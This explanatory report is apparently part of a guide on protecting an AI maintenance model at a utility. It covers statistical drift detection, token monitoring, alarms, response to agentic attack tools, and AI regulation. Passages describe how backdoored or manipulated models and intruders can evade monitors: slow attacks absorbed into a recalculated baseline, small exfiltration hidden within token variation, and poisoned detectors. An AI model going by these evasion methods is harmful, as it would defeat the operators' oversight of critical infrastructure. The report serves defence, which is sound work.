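No single error reaches 6 degrees, so the chart with fixed limits raises no alarm, but the cumulative sum raises one on day 10. That is close to its long-run average time to an alarm for a shift of this size. The averages below come from the normal distribution for the fixed limits and from standard statistical tables for the cumulative sum.

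| Shift in the average error | Fixed limits: average days to an alarm | Cumulative sum: average days to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1 degree | 155 | 38 |
| 2 degrees | 44 | 10 |
| 4 degrees | 6 | 4 |
| 6 degrees | 2 | 2.6 |

These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve, that one day's error doesn't affect the next, that the operator knows the normal average and standard deviation, and that both sums are at zero when the shift begins. The second assumption is often false in practice. If a heatwave makes the predictions too low for a week, the cumulative sum will raise more false alarms than the table shows.

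The cumulative sum chart detects small, lasting shifts much faster than the chart with fixed limits, but is slightly slower for very large ones. A backdoor that appears for one day might cause a single large error, so it makes sense to run both charts.

An alarm doesn't reveal its cause, because tampering, drift, a worn sensor and a failing bearing can all push the measured bearing temperature above the prediction. An attacker can also raise the alarm threshold without changing the temperature errors. If the operator recalculates the "normal" average every month from recent data, the effects of a slow attack gradually become part of that average. The reference period should stay fixed until an engineer approves a new one.

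### Unusual token use

Companies that rent out language models usually charge by the token, so the bill is a record of use. On 22 October 2026, CISA and agencies from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on managing tokens. *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026) explains that the price depends on the tokens sent to the model and those in its reply, and reports that the agencies recommend alerts for unusual activity.

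Executive Gov reports that the agencies suggest sending token counts to the system that collects security logs, because a sudden rise can signal data theft. It can also mean someone is trying to use up the organisation's token allowance, which the agencies call a denial-of-tokens attack, or run up its bill (denial of wallet).

One token is roughly four characters of English, so a megabyte of text is about 250,000 tokens. Suppose the agent that reads the generator's repair records uses 400,000 tokens a day. If an intruder made it copy out 20 megabytes of records, it would use an extra 5 million tokens, which should be easy to notice. If the intruder took one megabyte over ten days, daily use would rise by only about 6%, which could pass for normal variation.

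Harmless changes also cause spikes in token use. Agents often reprocess earlier text at each step, so a slightly longer task can use many more tokens. Counting tokens is an easy extra check for rented language models, but it doesn't work for the generator's predictive model, which doesn't use tokens.

### Too many alarms

CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes or unnecessary shutdowns. If the utility puts fixed three-sigma limits on each of the generator's 13 readings and checks them every minute, it will get about 50 false alarms a day. Checking daily averages instead would reduce that to about 13 a year.

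The control room should receive only alarms that require action during the shift, such as a missing prediction or a model that fails its signature check. A slow rise in prediction errors can go to the maintenance engineer the next morning. The utility should count how many alarms of each type turn out to be real, and adjust or remove the types that never do.

In CISA's exercise, the government organisation closed real alarms because nobody recognised the system involved. It is safer to pass an alarm to someone more senior whenever staff can't identify the system or its owner.

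Decoys produce very few false alarms. The utility could store a fake password labelled "generator model backup" that no employee has any reason to use, so any attempt to log in with it deserves immediate attention. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends deception against automated attacks because such attacks favour speed over stealth. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that decoys will have to change as attackers' tools change.

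### How much to record about staff

The logs used to detect theft also record how each employee works, including who starts late and who rejects the model's predictions. This monitoring can harm safety as well as privacy. Operators who expect criticism whenever they reject a prediction may stop doing so, and the plant would lose one of its last protections against a manipulated model.

The utility can record actions that affect the model without recording keystrokes, screens or private messages. It can replace names with codes, let the security team look up a name only after an alarm, and record who looked it up. Managers should not use the logs for performance reviews. After a year or two, the utility could delete the codes but keep the inputs and outputs, which investigators may still need.

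Codes give little protection at a small utility, where everyone knows who the only data scientist is. There, it matters more that staff know in advance what the utility records and who can read it.

Detailed records are also useful to an intruder. CISA's red team read security staff's emails and captured their screens to learn what the staff knew. Someone who stole a full record of a planner's habits could imitate those habits and avoid the alarms meant to catch a stolen account.

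### Attacks that outrun the response

On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use language models to automate stages of a cyberattack. CISA had responded to numerous incidents at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations but, according to MeriTalk, gave no exact number. CISA says the frameworks use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses but let attackers work faster and attack more targets at once.

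One of these frameworks, ARTEX, appeared on a public code-sharing site in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes a 13 November FBI notice that lists energy companies among the targets. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. MeriTalk also cites research by the security company Elastic, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

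CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and abnormal outgoing traffic, and collecting the logs on a separate, tamper-protected system. ARTEX generates a lot of noticeable activity, so detecting it may be easier than responding to it. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted by Help Net Security, points out that an alert can arrive within seconds while the decision to take a system offline may take an hour.

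The alert therefore asks organisations to name people with the authority to contain an attack and to practise their response. For the generator, the utility could agree on these powers in advance:

| Action | Who can start it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| End a session or isolate an office computer | Security software, automatically | One person can't work for an hour |
| Switch off the generator model | Anyone on shift | Inspections at fixed intervals |
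| Disconnect the plant from the office network | Shift manager | Planners lose live data |
| Stop the generator | Control-room operator, under the normal safety rules | Lost electricity production |

An attacker can cause disruption by setting off a false alarm that triggers an automatic response. Security software should therefore take only actions that the plant can easily tolerate, and it should never be able to lock the emergency accounts. Elastic's John Harmon recommends using AI to sort and respond to alarms, with people making the critical decisions. His company sells security software, but the eight-minute figure suggests that some steps can't wait for a meeting.

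### What to do after an alarm

Suppose the nightly comparison shows that the plant's server is producing different predictions from the approved model. The utility could respond as follows:

1. Switch off the model and return to inspections at fixed intervals. Inspect the bearing straight away, because the model may have been hiding a warning.
2. Disconnect the model's server from the network but leave it running, since turning it off would erase evidence in its memory. End any open sessions.
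3. Copy the logs, the server's memory and the suspect model files to separate storage. The FBI advises organisations to preserve evidence before they revoke access, but not to delay urgent containment, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*.
4. Revoke the passwords, keys and tokens that the attacker could have used, including those of AI agents. Check disabled accounts as well. CISA's team switched one back on at the water utility and used an application it owned to read everyone's email.
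5. Run the approved model on older logged inputs to find the first day on which the outputs differ. Look at who changed what in the days before.
6. Restore the last version from before that date, with its settings and software, on a clean server. Test it on the rig, then let it run for a while without anyone acting on its predictions.
7. Review every inspection that staff postponed or cancelled while the changed model was in use.

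Step 7 is easy to forget once the model is working again, but fixing the model does not repair a worn bearing. This is also why the log has to record the action taken as well as the prediction.

If an intruder is moving towards the control network, step 4 should come before step 3, even if some evidence is lost. In other cases the steps should stay in order, because revoking access too early can warn the attacker or, as with the Tensorlake malware, trigger the deletion of files.

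When a model directly controls equipment, the response to an alarm can't wait for someone to work through a list. CISA warns that problems with such a model can escalate before operators know about them, and advises setting thresholds at which the system goes back to conventional control. For example, a model that balances loads might send a signal every second to show that it is working. If the local controller received no signal for three seconds, or received an output outside the permitted range, it would ignore the model and use its own fixed rules. These limits have to be set in the controller so that an attacker who has taken over the model can't change them.

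### Running the plant without outside connections

A serious attack may force a utility to disconnect much more than one server. CISA's CI Fortify initiative, announced on 5 May 2026, asks operators of critical infrastructure to plan for a conflict in which the internet, telephone network and vendors are unavailable and attackers already have some access to the control network. JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense describes the initiative in POWER.

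CI Fortify has two objectives, isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting the control network from business and outside networks while continuing to supply essential services. Operators have to identify their priority customers and be able to run safely for "weeks to months while isolated". Recovery, for cases where isolation fails, covers documentation, backups, and practice in replacing systems or running them by hand.

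If a utility disconnected from its vendor, a model in the vendor's cloud would stop working immediately, but one on the utility's own server could keep running unless it had to contact a licence server when it restarted. CISA warns that licence servers can also prevent a utility from restoring a backup. The October token guidance tells infrastructure operators to keep manual alternatives ready in case an AI service becomes unavailable.

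Manual inspection is a practical substitute for the generator model. If a utility's ten generators each need a two-hour inspection every two weeks, three months without the model would take about 130 hours of work. Staff need to know how to do the inspections, and spare parts have to be on site. A demand forecast is harder to replace by hand, so a grid operator should keep a simpler forecasting method that runs locally on past demand and its own weather measurements.

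Isolation would also cut off a security company that monitors the utility's logs over the internet, so the plant needs its own copy of the logs and someone who can read them. Castellanos recommends practising the disconnection, because most utilities have more outside connections than they think. A planned one-day test would show which of these connections the generator model and its alarms depend on.

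## Which of these practices are required by law?

Most official advice on securing AI in critical infrastructure is not binding unless a law, regulator or contract requires operators to follow it. The binding rules are mostly general security laws for essential services, which cover an AI model only because it runs on equipment they already regulate. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI directly, but its main duties for infrastructure don't begin until December 2027.

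### What US agencies recommend

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure. It covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. DHS divides the work among five groups:

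- Cloud providers should check the hardware and software in their supply chain, test their systems and encrypt customers' data.
- AI developers should test models for vulnerabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure.
- Infrastructure operators should keep strong security controls around their AI systems and be open about how they use AI to serve the public.
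- Civil society, such as universities and unions, and government bodies make up the other two groups.

The company that rents out the training machine, the vendor and the utility would each have a share of the work for the generator model, but none of them has to do it. When DHS released the framework, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said it was up to companies to adopt it, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

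DHS wrote the framework with an advisory board that Mayorkas had set up in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but CISA's *Partner AI Publications* still listed the framework in September 2025, and a search found no notice of its withdrawal. The framework still seems to be available as advice, though newer guidance is more detailed.

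The December 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology is also voluntary. The NSA (2025) "encourages" operators to keep a human in the loop for critical decisions and to install failsafes, but it can't penalise a private utility that does neither. The May 2026 guidance on AI agents is voluntary too, although the NSA (2026) presents it as a guide for critical infrastructure, including the defence sector. CISA's zero-trust guide, its list of SBOM contents and CI Fortify are advisory, as are private frameworks such as SLSA and RAND's security levels.

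NIST plans to adapt its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. In their April 2026 concept note, Sheh and Stanley propose a profile of practices for operators "to consider". The profile is meant to define shared terms, address the need for predictable behaviour and safe failure, and help operators tell suppliers what they require. NIST's web page for the concept note, last updated in April, offered a mailing list for later announcements but no draft of the profile.

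Advice can still have legal consequences. A utility can make the December 2025 principles binding on a vendor by including them in the contract. After an accident, a court might also use published guidance to judge whether the utility took reasonable care. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI agents keep defensible records of how they reduced the risks, because the law firm expects compliance requirements to increase.

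### Searching for "super intelligence"

Anyone looking for US guidance now has to search for two terms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on their websites and in reports, policy documents and other texts that aren't laws. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI.

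Agencies don't have to revise older regulations, contracts or other historical documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A search for "AI" will therefore find the December 2025 principles but might miss CISA's October 2026 guidance on "SI tokens". Some older pages have changed anyway, including NIST's page on control overlays. A search for "super intelligence" alone also brings up work on hypothetical machines that surpass people at everything, the term's usual meaning.

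The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and to assess whether existing laws should adopt the term. US laws will continue to refer to artificial intelligence until Congress changes them.

### Binding rules for the US power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid and the larger power stations connected to it. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a standard, US grid companies have to follow it. Fines can exceed $1 million per day for each violation.

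The standards regulate equipment, whether or not it uses AI, according to how its failure or misuse would affect the grid. The strictest rules cover systems whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that balances loads in a control centre could easily meet that test. The generator model wouldn't, because it predicts failures 30 days ahead. A day-ahead demand forecast probably wouldn't either, even though a wrong forecast can contribute to a power cut. However, a server that shares a protected network with regulated equipment may need many of the same protections, whatever its model does.

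NERC divides systems into high, medium and low impact. For high- and medium-impact systems, utilities must check the source and integrity of new software where the supplier makes this possible, log security events, and train and vet staff before giving them access. A power station that produces less than 1,500 megawatts usually has low-impact systems, which are subject to fewer rules.

Those rules are becoming stricter. A new standard, CIP-003-9, took effect on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). It requires utilities to have documented security controls for vendors' remote access to low-impact systems. This requirement applied in full from the first day, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*.

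In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved a later version, CIP-003-11. It adds three controls: authenticating remote users, protecting their login details in transit and detecting malicious communications (Federal Register, 2026). NERC wants to prevent a coordinated attack on many small sites, each of which matters little alone. An attacker could carry out such an attack through a vendor with remote access to 300 small power stations.

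Another recent standard, CIP-015, covers monitoring inside the control network, according to Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities*. Such monitoring could reveal an intruder moving towards the model's server, but the standard doesn't require anyone to check whether the model's predictions are still right.

The standards are hard to apply to a model in a vendor's cloud because NERC designed them mainly for equipment that utilities control. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of standards that would offer a more flexible alternative for cloud and third-party systems. NERC was still exploring the idea in April.

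CIP-004 requires background checks and training for access, but an AI agent can't pass a background check. A February opinion post on Energy Central argues that NERC should never rewrite CIP-004 to treat agents like vetted employees, because nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it. The post concludes that agents should never control systems that operate or monitor the grid. This is stricter than the joint guidance, which allows agents to do low-risk work.

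US water utilities have no equivalent of the CIP standards. Utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to their electronic systems, every five years, but federal law doesn't prescribe which controls to adopt.

### Which systems the EU considers high-risk

The AI Act puts most of its security duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Railways and aircraft have their own product laws, which are due to include similar requirements later.

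In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

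Applied to the systems described earlier, the definition might work like this:

| AI system | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controller model that keeps a process in a safe state | High-risk | Its purpose is to prevent danger |
| Stability model that starts emergency measures on a grid | Probably high-risk | A missed warning could let the grid fail |
| Day-ahead demand forecast | Unclear | Mainly improves efficiency, but a large error can contribute to a power cut |
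| Generator maintenance model | Probably not high-risk | It advises planners, and separate devices protect the generator |
| Cyberattack detector at a water plant | Probably not high-risk | The Act's introduction excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |

The last row shows a gap, since an attacker who poisons the detector can then interfere with the pumps unnoticed. *Recital 55* of that introduction defines safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property.

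No court has tested these classifications, because the duties haven't begun. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once. That assessment rests on the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which aren't binding and predate the July definition. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

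### What the AI Act requires, and when

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The system must cope with errors and faults, for instance by switching to a backup, and resist outsiders who try to change its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, its security must include measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to mislead the system. No other law discussed here addresses these attacks so directly, but Article 15 doesn't specify which tests to use or how many backdoors they should find.

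Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Vendors and operators normally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for both of the late-discovered incidents mentioned earlier.

Most of these duties fall on the "provider", usually the vendor. A utility that builds a high-risk model for its own use is the model's provider. A utility can also become the provider by substantially modifying a vendor's system or by using it for a high-risk purpose the vendor didn't intend. The vendor then has to supply documentation, explain known limitations and provide access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

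A company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help it needs. People who publish free, open-source tools are exempt, so a provider can't use this rule to get security information from the maintainers of PyTorch or LiteLLM and has to screen their packages itself.

The fine for breaking the rules for high-risk systems can be up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

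The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI built into products covered by their own EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use when the new duties take effect in December 2027 are largely exempt. A vendor that puts the first copy of a load-balancing model into service in November 2027 can keep selling that model after December without meeting the duties, provided the design doesn't change significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which may affect some publicly owned utilities.

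This exemption could discourage vendors from improving the security of an old design. It's also unclear whether retraining a model every three months would count as a significant change. A utility that buys a system before December 2027 should therefore put the security requirements in its contract.

Every organisation that uses AI, even for a low-risk purpose like the generator model, must already take measures to improve its staff's understanding of AI. It doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

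### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Two other EU laws cover security in general. The NIS2 directive applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and water. They must manage security risks from their suppliers and from the systems they buy or develop, and control who has access. After a significant incident, they must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. NIS2 takes effect through each country's own laws, so the details vary. It doesn't set separate rules for AI, but a tampered model that disrupted the electricity supply could trigger the reporting duty.

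The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell software and connected devices. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they also have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, control access to those products, provide security updates and draw up an SBOM. They don't have to give the SBOM to customers, so a utility that wants it needs to ask for it in the contract.

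Under the July amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The vendor still has to show that the system is accurate and robust. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover a model that a utility builds only for itself, because the utility isn't selling it.

### The UK and Australia

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover the whole life of a system, from secure design and supply chains to monitoring and the disposal of old models. The European standards organisation ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code later that year. Vendors in any country can follow the specification, and buyers can require it by contract, but neither document is binding by itself. Regulations from 2018 impose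 general security duties on operators of essential services in the UK.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 doesn't regulate AI as such, but it requires many operators to maintain a programme that deals with risks from cyberattacks, staff and suppliers, and to adopt a recognised security framework. If the generator model created a serious risk to a covered power station, the programme would have to address that risk. These operators must also report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agents is only advice.

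### The four practices compared

In this table, "binding" means a law requires some form of the practice for the organisations and systems it covers. "US and allied guidance" includes the DHS framework, the two joint guides and NIST's publications.

| Practice | US and allied guidance | NERC CIP | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act, vendors (from December 2027) | UK code and ETSI specification | Australia's infrastructure act |
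|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure development environment | Advisory | Absent | Binding | Binding | Binding | Advisory | Absent |
| Screening before use | Advisory | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Advisory | Absent |
| Access control | Advisory | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Advisory | Binding |
| Monitoring of use | Advisory | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Advisory | Absent |

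The security framework an Australian operator adopts may still include the practices marked absent. A "binding" rule can also require much less than the practices described earlier. For example, a US utility can satisfy NERC's software check by confirming that a vendor's update is genuine, even if the model inside has a backdoor.

### Should these practices be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory rules point out that years of good advice have not been enough. Many of the hundreds of US water systems attacked in 2026 had default passwords or none. The coalition that wants CISA to impose binding OT rules on federal agencies makes a similar case, although its members include companies that sell security products. EU lawmakers chose binding rules for AI partly because of its vulnerability to attack. The economic argument for mandatory rules is that a utility left to decide alone may spend too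 little on protecting a model, because it pays the full cost of protection while its customers bear much of the cost of a power cut.

Under Mayorkas, DHS preferred cooperation, and much of the industry agreed. IBM's *DHS* quotes its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, calling the DHS framework "a powerful tool". IBM sells AI systems, so binding rules could add to its costs. Morrison Foerster thought the framework's recommendations might become industry standard without a law.

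In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two water associations challenged this in court, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers and that small systems would struggle to pay. The agency withdrew the instruction that October.

A better argument for voluntary guidance is that it can be issued faster than binding rules. Agencies from five countries published advice on AI agents in May 2026, while the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months because the supporting standards were late. NERC is still working out how its rules should apply to cloud services, which utilities have used for years.

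It is hard to tell how well mandatory rules have protected the grid. According to RTO Insider (2026), NERC received only one report of a qualifying cyber incident in 2025. This could mean that the rules work, that few attackers tried or that the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow. Specialists at a workshop held by the grid's regional reliability body for Texas warned that complying with the CIP standards isn't enough to make a utility secure. Organizations also miss mandatory requirements. For example, most US federal agencies are overdue on their device inventories.

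The case for a legal mandate is strongest where an inspector can easily check compliance. An inspector can see whether a controller is connected to the internet, whether a vendor's account expires and whether the utility keeps logs. Nobody can yet certify that a model has no backdoor, so a law requiring this would produce paperwork without improving safety. Lawmakers could instead require utilities to keep a tested way of running the plant without the model, and leave the choice of detection methods to guidance that agencies can update quickly.
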